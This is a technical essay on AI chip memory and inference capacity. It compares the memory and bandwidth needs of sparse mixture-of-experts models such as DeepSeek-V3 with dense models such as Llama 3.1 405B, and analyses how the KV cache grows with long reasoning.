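One way the H200 could still improve ability is by letting an agent with a deadline write 43% more tokens before time runs out. By Ord's rule of thumb, that is worth 0.7 × log₁₀(1.43), or 0.11 orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to using about 29% more pretraining compute. The gain is real but small compared with the four- or fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

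The H200 can also hold larger models. Wing calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, needs about 1,053 GB in 16 bits. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, but one with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so its owner must compress the model or split it across servers. Doing so seems mainly to slow the model down. In a late-2024 benchmark that Wing cites, eight H100s still ran the model at 643 tokens per second, about a third of the roughly 1,970 that eight of AMD's MI300X chips reached with 1,536 GB. The AMD chips differ in more than memory, so this is weaker evidence than the H200's.

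### More than one hardware number

Other researchers think that neither memory nor arithmetic adequately measures even deployment, because one machine can run at very different speeds. Nexithon Technologies reports two results that the benchmark group MLCommons published in November 2026 for NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 per second and waited over nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user, and the wait was a fifth of a second.

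*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for each chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could serve and expresses the result as a multiple of NVIDIA's GB300. The figures are modelled estimates for AI agents, which call tools and build up long contexts.

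By this measure, as Nexithon Technologies describes the results, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, with only 2.5 times the arithmetic rate. Memory size would not have predicted the gain either. SemiAnalysis lists 268 GB of usable memory for the B300, which uses the same generation of processor as the GB300. That is only 3.4 times the H100's 80 GB.

Links between chips explain part of the rest. The index gives a GB300 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, although the main difference is that fast links join GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight. In a larger group, each chip holds less of the model and has more memory left for users' caches. In 8 bits, the two-trillion-parameter model spread over eight chips takes 250 GB of each chip's 268 GB and leaves 18 GB for caches. Spread over 72 chips, it takes 28 GB of each and leaves 240 GB. In 4 bits the difference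 is smaller, with 143 GB left per chip in a group of eight and 254 GB in a group of 72.

Slower storage can have a large effect too. WEKA, which sells storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested one server of eight B300s on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 512 active sessions drawn from real coding work. Nexithon Technologies reports that the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour when it could keep old caches on shared solid-state drives. With HBM alone, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing context it had already processed. WEKA has an obvious interest in the result, but it suggests that counting HBM is an unreliable way to measure capacity, because output nearly quadrupled while HBM stayed the same.

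Epoch has also combined the index with its sales data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose nearly 1.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, arithmetic accounts for about three-fifths of the growth, and memory, links and other changes account for the rest.

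A fleet with more capacity doesn't necessarily serve more users. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data showing that agentic work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If every customer moved from chat to agents, a fleet with 4.6 times the capacity could serve fewer than a third as many requests as before. The index measures how much work a fleet can do, but doesn't show whether that work is many easy tasks or fewer hard ones. It also can't show that models are improving, because it keeps the workload the same. Epoch has a separate Capabilities Index for that, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as a combined score from many benchmarks.

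### Capacity, bandwidth and chips without HBM

Memory capacity alone can explain little of the reported performance gain in NVIDIA's latest generation. HBM capacity per chip rose by roughly 3% from Blackwell Ultra (the B300 and GB300) to Vera Rubin. Elmeleegy (2026), writing for NVIDIA in *More Performance From Every Byte*, says throughput per dollar on agentic work rose by up to 30 times. That figure comes from SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, an open test of coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*).

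The "up to" figure depends on the speed at which the vendor chooses to compare the two systems. Near the older system's top speed, where it can serve very few users, almost any newer system will win by a huge factor. NVIDIA also raised bandwidth far more than capacity, with a move to a newer type of HBM, and redesigned its processors, links and software together. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against counting gigabytes but little evidence against counting bandwidth.

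Elmeleegy explains why gigabytes eventually stop helping. More HBM holds more caches and so more simultaneous users, but they all share the same bandwidth. If the chip reads everything in its memory at each step, then

most memory a chip can use = bandwidth ÷ tokens per second promised to each user

At 30 tokens per second, a B200 can read up to 267 GB in the time allowed for each token, more than the 180 GB it holds. At 60 tokens per second, it can read only 133 GB, so the other 47 GB can only hold idle data, such as paused conversations. A company that sells fast answers therefore gains less from extra memory capacity than one that sells slower, cheaper ones.

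Groq and Cerebras chips have no HBM, so they add nothing to a total of HBM bandwidth. They keep the weights in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory built into the processor. A Groq chip can read its SRAM at 150 TB/s, nearly 19 times the bandwidth of a B200. Epoch's bandwidth series leaves out both companies because they are small, but they may not stay small. NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

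Adding SRAM to the totals would create new errors. Each Groq chip holds less than a gigabyte, so one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes more than 70 of them. A bandwidth total would count 70 Groq chips as about 1,300 B200s, even though they have almost no room for users' caches and couldn't serve nearly as many people. The same chips would count as less than one B200 in a capacity total, though they could generate text far faster for a single user.

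The TEAS benchmark, from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, reports cost, speed and accuracy for each kind of work instead of giving chips a single ranking. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) announced it in September. It tests chips from NVIDIA and AMD alongside newer designs from Cerebras and Tenstorrent. The researchers write, "The cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." These results help buyers who know what the chips are for, but regulators usually don't know that, and a legal threshold has to be a number, so cruder measures will probably remain in use for some time.

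## How much memory sparse expert models need

The case for memory starts with the claim that mixture-of-experts models store far more parameters per operation than dense models do. The earlier comparison was between Qwen3 and a hypothetical dense model. A better test is to compare DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, with a real dense model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier.

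### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

V3 has 61 layers. The first three have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has a shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* lists the dimensions for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 with the same architecture. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, so

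one expert = 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters

all routed experts = 58 × 256 × 44 million ≈ 654 billion parameters

Routed experts hold 97% of the 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek's model. The rest (attention, the shared experts, the three dense layers and the vocabulary tables) total about 17 billion, nearly all of which are used for every token. Each token also uses eight routed experts in each of 58 layers, which adds another 20 billion and gives the 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reports.

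DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion. The formulas from the background section then give:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 ÷ Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters stored | 671 billion | 405 billion | 1.7 |
| Operations per token | 74 billion | 810 billion | 0.09 |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.09 |
| Parameters stored per operation on one token | 9.1 | 0.5 | 18 |
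| Parameters stored per 10¹⁵ pretraining FLOP | 204 | 10.7 | 19 |

The claim holds by a wide margin, since V3 needs 18 times as much memory per unit of arithmetic as Llama. Most of that difference comes from V3 doing one-eleventh of the arithmetic, because it stores only 1.7 times as many parameters. With both models in 8 bits, V3's weights need four B200s and Llama's need three. As released, V3 is the smaller download, at roughly 670 GB in 8 bits compared with 810 GB for Llama in 16 bits.

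Pretraining FLOP and weight memory rank these models in opposite orders. V3 used a tenth of Llama's pretraining FLOP, which puts it below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while Llama exceeds it. But V3's weights take up more memory than Llama's when both are stored in the same number format. Which ranking better matches the models' abilities depends on how much the idle experts add to V3's performance.

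### The newest open models

Most of the large open models since V3 are sparser. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with 8 of 384 experts active. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 16 of 896 for the released configuration of its successor, Kimi K3. The Korean model A.X K2 has the same expert counts as V3. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers raised the number of routed experts from 192 to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion. Its experts are the same size as V3's, so the 64 extra experts per layer add about 165 billion parameters but almost no arithmetic.

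DeepSeek has released two generations of models since V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large and a small model. In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Total ÷ active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 |
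| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing | 552 | 16 | 35 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion total parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), so the largest of these models are now about four times the size of V3.

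The rising ratio overstates how fast memory needs are growing, partly because developers also train on more tokens. V4-Pro is 1.8 times as sparse as V3, but DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, 2.2 times as many. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it has about 165 parameters per 10¹⁵ FLOP, compared with 204 for V3.

The other reason is that V4 stores its routed experts in a 4-bit format. If they make up 97% of V4-Pro, as they do in V3, the whole model takes about 820 GB, only 1.2 times as much as V3, though it has 2.4 times the parameters. That is 8.4 bytes of weights per operation on one token, slightly less than the 9.1 for V3 in 8 bits. A dense model could also use 4 bits, so the gap between sparse and dense models remains.

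Kimi K3.1 Pro, an update of K3 that Moonshot released in October, is at the top of the range. The same compression reduces its weights from 5.6 TB at 16 bits to 1.4 TB at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Eight B200s have 1.44 TB of memory in total, so even the compressed weights leave almost no room for caches.

A new model doesn't always need more memory than the last. In September, DeepSeek began sending all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, which has about a third of the parameters and, according to the company, better benchmark results.

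### Storing experts and reading them

Because a decode step reads only the experts that its batch needs, V3's demand for bandwidth differs greatly from its demand for capacity. If routers choose evenly and independently, a batch of B users in 8 bits reads

GB per step ≈ 17 + 654 × (1 − (31/32)^B)

where 31/32 is the chance that one token misses a given expert. Llama reads 405 GB at every step, whatever the batch.

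| Users in the batch | V3, GB per step | V3, GB per token | Llama, GB per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 405 |
| 8 | 164 | 20 | 51 |
| 32 | 434 | 14 | 13 |
| 128 | 660 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 671 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

For a single user, V3 needs one-eleventh of the bandwidth Llama needs. Their needs are equal at about 28 users, and beyond that V3's approaches 1.7 times Llama's, the ratio of their stored parameters. The factor of 18 shows up as idle arithmetic units rather than in bandwidth, because V3 does so little arithmetic with each byte it reads.

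On a B200, reading and arithmetic take equal time at a batch of about 280, and for a sparse model that means 280 tokens per expert. Each V3 expert gets 8/256 of the batch on average, so

batch needed = 280 × 256/8 ≈ 9,000

Kimi K3, with 16 of 896 experts active, needs a batch of about 15,700 tokens. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* derives the same rule and notes that it doesn't depend on the number of chips. Adding chips spreads the experts out, but each expert still gets the same share of the tokens.

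Nine thousand simultaneous users at 20 tokens per second each would produce 15.6 billion tokens a day. A national chatbot can easily reach that volume, but a company serving only its own thousand employees can't, so some of its hardware sits idle. Long texts increase the memory needed further. V3's cache for a text of 131,072 tokens takes about 9.2 GB, so nine thousand such texts need 83 TB, the memory of about 460 B200s.

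### Two analyses that disagree

Llama is an imperfect comparison for V3 because the two differ in data, attention and much else. In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), who both work at the chipmaker AMD, instead compare V3 with a hypothetical dense model of equal quality. They conclude that sparse models carry a "double penalty" when they serve users.

Their argument needs two numbers. The first, s, is the fraction of experts that each token uses, which is 8/256 or 0.031 for V3. The second, q, is how many times larger than the sparse model's active size a dense model must be to match its quality. In a large batch, the sparse model reads all its expert weights at each step, and its dense rival reads q × s times that amount. Hence

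weights read by the sparse model ÷ weights read by the dense one ≈ 1 / (q × s)

The sparse model reads more per token than the dense model whenever q × s is below one. With q = 5, the product for V3 is 0.156, so it reads 6.4 times as much per token as the dense model. Idle experts also take up memory that could have held caches, so fewer users fit and each reading of the weights serves fewer tokens.

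Adhinarayanan and Jayasena model these effects on a cluster of 64 chips with the B200's memory and arithmetic. Their dense model beats V3 by a factor of 2.1 with texts of a thousand tokens, 5.3 at 16,000 and 4.5 at 128,000. The lead disappears at 16 million tokens, where only one text fits on the cluster. They get a factor of 4.4 for Qwen3 at 128,000 tokens and 1.6 for Grok-1, which has only eight large experts per layer and uses two. They suggest that developers use sparsity mainly to save on training, then teach a dense model to imitate the sparse one and serve the dense model.

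*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the links between chips and the uneven popularity of experts limit inference more than memory bandwidth does. It simulates R1 on 32 B200s, with the experts split evenly among them. Because MLA keeps the caches small, 7,360 texts of 8,192 tokens fit in memory at once with 16-bit numbers. That gives each expert about 230 tokens, roughly four-fifths of the break-even point, and storing the weights in 8 bits frees enough memory to reach that point.

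The paper also reports that GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, fits only 124 such texts on the same chips. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity. GPT-3 uses ordinary attention and its cache is 67 times as large per token, but a dense model could also use MLA. The AMD study tests the effect of sparsity better because it gives both models the same attention mechanism.

The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both imply that long texts leave expert layers with too few tokens to keep the hardware busy, but they differ on how large the resulting loss is. With texts of 131,072 tokens, 32 B200s hold about 550 of V3's caches, so each expert gets 17 tokens, far below 280.

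### Testing the AMD model

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculated their throughput figures rather than measuring them. The lack of measurements matters more because their main result is hard to reconcile with their own batch sizes.

At 128,000 tokens, the cost model fits 244 texts on the cluster with V3 and 267 with the dense model, filling the memory in both cases. Each decode step reads every weight and cache once, so it reads all the occupied memory and takes the same time with either model. Throughput should therefore differ only by the number of texts, which is 9% higher for the dense model. The factor of 4.5 arises because V3 reads six times as much memory per token as the dense model in the cost model. Since both models fill the same amount of memory, that gap is possible only if the chips read the experts several times in each step, and the paper gives no reason why they should.

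The batch of 244 is itself low. Sixty-four chips with 180 GB each have 11,520 GB of memory. The weights take 671 GB, and the rest can hold caches for about 1,180 texts at 9.2 GB each. If every chip keeps its own copy of the 17 billion parameters outside the routed experts, 1,060 caches still fit. Memory would limit the batch to 244 only if each cache took almost five times its published size or three-quarters of the memory were unusable.

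Duplicate caches may explain some of this. The AMD set-up splits each attention layer across eight chips. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* points out that every chip in such a group must store the entire MLA cache, because all the heads share one compressed cache. The paper recommends giving each chip a complete copy of the attention weights and having it serve its own users instead.

The search for good layouts also covers only those that spread experts over at most eight chips. The effect is clearest for Switch-C, a Google model from 2021 with 2,048 experts per layer and about 1.6 trillion parameters. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena find that it can't process even one long text on 64 chips. Stored in 8 bits, its weights take up 1,600 GB, a seventh of the cluster's memory. But split over eight chips, they need 200 GB per chip, and each chip has only 180 GB, so the eight-chip limit probably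 makes the model "infeasible".

The formula for the size of the dense comparison model, q × s × total parameters, gives 5 × 0.031 × 671 ≈ 105 billion. This is too low because s counts only routed experts, while V3 also runs its attention and shared experts on every token. V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, or 5.5%. Since q is defined as a multiple of the active size, the dense model should have 5 × 37 = 185 billion parameters. With that correction, V3's weight reading falls from 6.4 times the dense model's to 3.6 times.

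The value of q is the weakest input. It comes from sparse models much smaller than V3, chiefly those in a 2022 paper from Microsoft called DeepSpeed-MoE. A sparse model with 350 million active parameters reached a loss of 2.29, against 2.60 for a dense model of the same active size. With 1.3 billion the figures were 2.12 and 2.34. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena convert loss to size with a scaling law:

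q = (dense loss ÷ sparse loss)^(1/0.076)

This gives a q of 5.3 for the smaller pair and 3.7 for the larger. Because the exponent is about 13, a 1% error in the ratio of losses changes q by 14%. Two points are also too few to extrapolate to V3, which has 28 times as many active parameters as the larger of those models. The true q for V3 could be smaller, which would shrink the dense model and favour it in the comparison, or larger, which would favour V3.

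A simple recalculation changes the 4.5-fold gap considerably. The table below assumes B200s with full memories, texts of 131,072 tokens, 8-bit weights, 16-bit caches, and a dense model of 185 billion parameters with V3's attention. It leaves out communication and working memory.

| Chips | Texts that fit, V3 | Texts that fit, dense | Dense model's lead in tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
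| 4 | 5 | 58 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 83 | 136 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 552 | 605 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 1,177 | 1,230 | 1.05 |

(With four chips V3 does better than the number of texts suggests, because five users need only a fraction of the experts.)

Storing idle experts is a problem mainly for small installations. On 64 chips, the caches take up sixteen times as much memory as V3's weights, so the size of the expert pool hardly matters. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena see the same trend in their results, where the gap in batch size widens when the cluster shrinks from 64 chips to 32.

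The order reverses with shorter texts. When their memory is full, 64 chips hold nearly 19,000 texts of 8,192 tokens each. At peak rates, the arithmetic for one step takes about 23 milliseconds for V3 and 44 for the dense model, so V3 would produce about 1.8 times as many tokens, not counting communication time.

In the AMD model, communication is V3's main bottleneck at short lengths, taking 17 times as long as the arithmetic. The timings in *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* imply a much lower ratio. With 128 users per chip, one exchange of tokens between chips takes 17.65 microseconds over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. V3 makes two exchanges in each of 58 layers, for a total of about 2 milliseconds per step, roughly the same as the 8-bit arithmetic on the weights. Over InfiniBand, a slower network, each exchange takes 151.8 microseconds and the total is 17.6 milliseconds, or about eight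 times as long as the arithmetic, which is still only half the AMD ratio.

### What DeepSeek's own service shows

Both analyses model serving rather than measure it in production, though the 2025 paper checked its simulator against real H100s and published communication timings. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) provides an independent check, with production figures from 24 hours in February 2025. DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. For decoding, it spread the experts over groups of 144 chips, eighteen times the widest split in the AMD search.

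Each server of eight H800s produced about 14,800 tokens per second while decoding, or 1,850 per chip, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. That implies about 88 users per chip and 12,700 per group. Each expert therefore processed about 400 tokens at a time, or 350 after allowing for DeepSeek's extra copies of busy experts. Both figures exceed the H800's break-even point of about 295, so DeepSeek was filling the batch that its sparse model needs. The 168 billion tokens it generated that day are about eleven times what one full batch on B200s would produce in a day at 20 tokens per second per user.

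The same figures suggest that memory bandwidth wasn't the service's main bottleneck. With texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, each chip had to read about 22 GB of weights and 31 GB of caches per step, which takes 16 milliseconds on an H800. Users waited about 48 milliseconds for each token. Arithmetic at the peak rate accounts for at most another 11 milliseconds, some of which overlaps with the reading. The rest was presumably due to moving tokens between chips, waiting for the busiest experts, and gaps in demand. This fits the 2025 paper's emphasis on links and balance, although the H800's slow links make it an extreme case.

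A dense model would probably not have been much faster than V3's measured rate. With 185 billion parameters and the same attention, it would need about 370 billion operations per token for its weights and 85 billion for attention over 5,000 tokens. An H800 running at its peak could process about 3,700 tokens per second, twice V3's measured rate. The AMD study's smaller comparison model, with 105 billion parameters, could reach 2.8 times V3's rate. Real systems run well short of peak, so the true advantage would be smaller, and there might be none. For texts of this length, the AMD results imply an advantage of 2.1 to 5.3 times, on faster chips with better links. The production data can't be used to test the 4.5-fold figure directly, because few of DeepSeek's texts were near 128,000 tokens.

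Large groups of chips also have drawbacks. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* compares one group of 256 B200s, where each chip holds one expert per layer, with eight groups of 32, each with a full copy of the model. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the two setups do equally well as long as the links are fast and the router uses experts evenly. With 16,384 tokens, the single group does better because it stores the experts once instead of eight times, leaving more room for caches. When some experts are much more popular than others, the small groups do better because each chip holds eight experts per layer, whose loads partly even out. At the highest skew tested, the imbalance between chips in the large group was six times as large as in the small groups.

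Newer models may depend even more on their links. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and software settings. Communication took 89% of the average run, and 96% for V4-Flash. Those averages include many poor arrangements. The fastest K3 run took 0.23 seconds and the slowest took 3.55, although the total of stored weights was the same.

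### What would settle it

Existing evidence is enough to establish that sparse models store more weights per operation at every scale. In the newest open models, total parameters are about 20 to 35 times active parameters. It is still unclear how much bandwidth those weights need, and how much they reduce throughput, in a large service.

The direct test would be to train a sparse and a dense model on the same data with the same attention until they score equally well, then serve both on the same chips. Runs on 8, 64 and 256 chips, with texts of 1,000, 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, would cover the range in dispute. Useful measurements would be the batch that fits, the bytes each chip reads per step and the time spent on communication, because the AMD study and the 2025 paper predict different values for all three. Training the pair would also give a measured value for q, which is currently estimated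 from models with about a billion active parameters. Any operator that already runs V3 could do a partial test without training, by filling 64 chips with texts of 128,000 tokens and checking whether the number that fits is closer to 244 or to 1,100.

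## How much memory long reasoning needs

An MoE model's weights occupy the same amount of memory whether the model answers immediately or reasons for an hour. The KV cache grows with every token, so it is the part of memory most likely to reflect how much a model reasons. But a large total cache could come from long reasoning or from serving many customers.

### The cache for one chain of reasoning

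Llama 3.1 405B uses ordinary attention with 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128, which comes to 516,096 bytes of cache per token in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 uses MLA, which stores 576 numbers per layer for each token:

V3 cache per token = (512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

The cache for a text of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 68 GB in Llama and 9.2 GB in V3. For a chain of reasoning of 32,768 tokens, V3's cache takes 2.3 GB, about a third of one percent of the 671 GB that its 8-bit weights take. If a few hundred users gave V3 hard problems and it ran about 290 such chains at once, the caches would take as much memory as the weights, doubling the total.

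Other models have much larger caches for their size. The table assumes 8-bit weights and 16-bit caches.

| Model | Weights (GB) | Cache per token (bytes) | One 32,768-token chain (GB) | Chains that equal the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 131,072 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 | 327,680 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 516,096 | 16.9 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 70,272 | 2.3 | 290 |

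In *MosaicKV*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate the cache needed for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of these models, under a heavier load. Eight requests of 128,000 tokens each need 128 GB, so each request takes 16 GB, as much memory as the model's 16-bit weights. At a million tokens each, the eight requests need 1 TB.

Small models need the most cache relative to their size, because cache shrinks much more slowly than weights as models get smaller. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that doubling the parameters of a Qwen3 model enlarges its cache by only 18%. The smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, has 1.2 GB of weights and needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens.

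### How MLA shrinks the cache

A model with 128 attention heads, each with its own key and value of 128 numbers, would store 32,768 numbers per layer for every token. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048, because 16 query heads share each key and value. MLA multiplies each token's vector by a matrix that compresses it to 512 numbers, and caches those 512 numbers instead of full keys and values. Each head has its own matrices for expanding them into a key and a value.

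Expanding every earlier token's record at every step would take a lot of arithmetic. The system avoids this by moving the matrix to the other side of the comparison. If c is an earlier token's record, W is a head's key matrix and q is that head's query, then

q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

The chip transforms the query once and compares it directly with the compressed records in the cache. For values, it averages those records and expands only the average.

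Word order complicates this because DeepSeek's models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position. The rotation would come between q and W and differ for every earlier token, so the system couldn't move W across to q. MLA therefore keeps the position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. The total is 576 numbers per layer, 57 times fewer than 32,768.

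MLA's memory savings require more arithmetic. For every earlier token, each head now compares 576 numbers and averages 512, instead of 128 for each. Sadhukhan and colleagues object that MLA does nothing to reduce attention's arithmetic, and there is a lot of it in long texts. With 32,768 earlier tokens, V3 performs about 560 billion operations for attention and 74 billion for the weights to process each new token.

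On a B200 with 16-bit numbers, V3 takes 0.29 milliseconds to read that cache and 0.25 milliseconds to do the attention arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B takes 2.1 milliseconds for the read and 0.12 for the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth clearly limits attention in Llama, while long reasoning in V3 uses nearly equal shares of the chip's bandwidth and arithmetic capacity.

### Storing a cache and rereading it

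In both kinds of attention, the chip rereads the whole cache for each new token. The memory that a chain occupies grows in proportion to its length, but the total amount of reading grows with the square of the length:

bytes of cache read while writing n tokens ≈ cache per token × n² ÷ 2

V3 reads about 38 TB of cache in total to generate a chain of 32,768 tokens, and four times as much for a chain twice as long. For a single user, weights still account for most of the traffic. V3 reads 37 GB of them per token, and the cache adds 6% to that at 32,768 tokens and 25% at 131,072.

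Batching changes the balance, since users share the weights but not the caches. Singh derives the length of text at which the two kinds of reading are equal:

crossover length = weight bytes read per step ÷ (users × cache bytes per token)

| Users in the batch | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 122,500 | 427,200 | 1,570,000 | 530,000 |
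| 8 | 15,300 | 53,400 | 196,200 | 290,000 |
| 32 | 3,800 | 13,400 | 49,000 | 193,000 |
| 256 | 480 | 1,700 | 6,100 | 37,000 |

The Llama columns show Singh's calculations for 16-bit weights. The V3 column applies the same formula to V3's 8-bit weights, using the expert reads calculated in the previous section. With 256 users, cache reads exceed weight reads after about three pages of text in Llama-3-70B and after a short book's worth in V3.

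Singh's lengths are calculated rather than measured, but measurements on Llama 3.1 8B agree reasonably well. Qiang and colleagues find that attention takes 84.7% of the time between tokens at a context length of 128,000 tokens and 97.9% at a million. For eight requests of those lengths, Singh's formula puts the cache's share of memory traffic at 89% and 98.5%. In a separate test with a single 256,000-token text, Qiang and colleagues found that an A800 chip used 90.5% of its memory bandwidth, while its general-purpose arithmetic units were about 10% busy.

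How much a smaller cache speeds up answers also depends on the number of users. Singh considers storing Llama-3-70B's cache in 2 bits per number instead of 16, with texts of 128,000 tokens. This makes answers at most 1.25 times as fast for one user and up to 4.8 times as fast for a batch of 32 users.

### Length and users in the same total

A service's total cache memory depends on the number of questions and on how long the model thinks about each one:

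cache memory in use = questions per second × seconds per answer × average cache per answer

At a fixed request rate and generation speed, total cache memory grows with the square of answer length, because a longer answer takes more time to generate and has a larger average cache. If V3 receives 100 questions per second and reasons for 10,000 tokens on each at 40 tokens per second, it has 25,000 answers in progress. Their caches hold an average of 5,000 tokens each and take up 8.8 TB in total. If it reasons for 30,000 tokens instead, it has 75,000 answers in progress with an average of 15,000 tokens each, and the total is 79 TB.

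Reasoning three times as long therefore takes nine times the cache memory, as much as serving nine times as many questions at the original length. This supports the view that memory demand rises with the amount of reasoning, and shows that it rises faster than the token count. It doesn't show whether the longer answers are better.

### Experiments that connect memory to accuracy

Two studies from 2025 measured how much memory long reasoning needs in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One counted the memory a model reads to produce each answer, and the other counted the memory that producing the answer takes up.

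Sadhukhan and colleagues combine arithmetic and reading into one cost, converting bytes into operations with the B200's ridge point:

cost of an answer = operations + bytes read × ridge point

They leave out weight reads, assuming a large batch shares them. They then vary how long each model may reason, or how many attempts it gets, on problems from AIME (an American high-school mathematics contest) and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

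Long reasoning gives small models much less of an advantage when cache reads are counted along with arithmetic. A model with 4 billion parameters can write 24,000 tokens with the same amount of arithmetic that a model with 14 billion uses to write 8,000. When cache reads are included, the smaller model can write only 9,000 tokens with the same resources, which is often too few to make up for its weaknesses.

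When models are compared by combined resource use, the 14-billion-parameter model beats the 4- and 8-billion models even at accuracies below 40%. Only the 14- and 32-billion models gain enough from chains longer than 10,000 tokens to justify the extra resources. Choosing models by this measure cuts the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The switch comes at about 14 billion parameters for Qwen3 and about 7 billion for a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

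The study counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right. This overstates performance in real use, where someone without the answer key would have to pick the right one.

In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) studied how best to divide a fixed memory budget between weights and cache. They ran about 1,700 combinations of model size, number format, reasoning length, number of samples and cache compression. The tests were the 2025 AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To control reasoning length, they set limits from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, added "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early, and demanded a final answer once it reached the limit.

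For small memory budgets, larger weights improved accuracy more than longer reasoning did. With about 2.6 GB of memory, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned for 6,000 tokens beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reasoned for 18,000, both in 8 bits. With about 3.9 GB, a 4-billion-parameter model in 4 bits with 10,000 tokens beat the 1.7-billion-parameter model in 8 bits with 18,000. Once the weights took up about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model in 8 bits, longer reasoning helped more than larger weights. For budgets above 10 GB, the best combinations all used more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning, and accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning until it levelled off.

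More parameters in 4 bits worked best for science questions, while fewer parameters in 8 or 16 bits worked best for mathematics. In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model in 8 bits beat a 14-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, even though its weights took up slightly less memory. Even within one family of models, therefore, the benefit of additional memory depends on how it is used and on the subject.

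The two studies place the switch to longer reasoning at different model sizes, mainly because they count different things. Sadhukhan and colleagues leave out the weights, which favours large models and raises the threshold. Kim and colleagues count all the weights against a single user. When they let 16 requests share the weights, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was never the best choice at any budget, which moves their results toward those of the other study.

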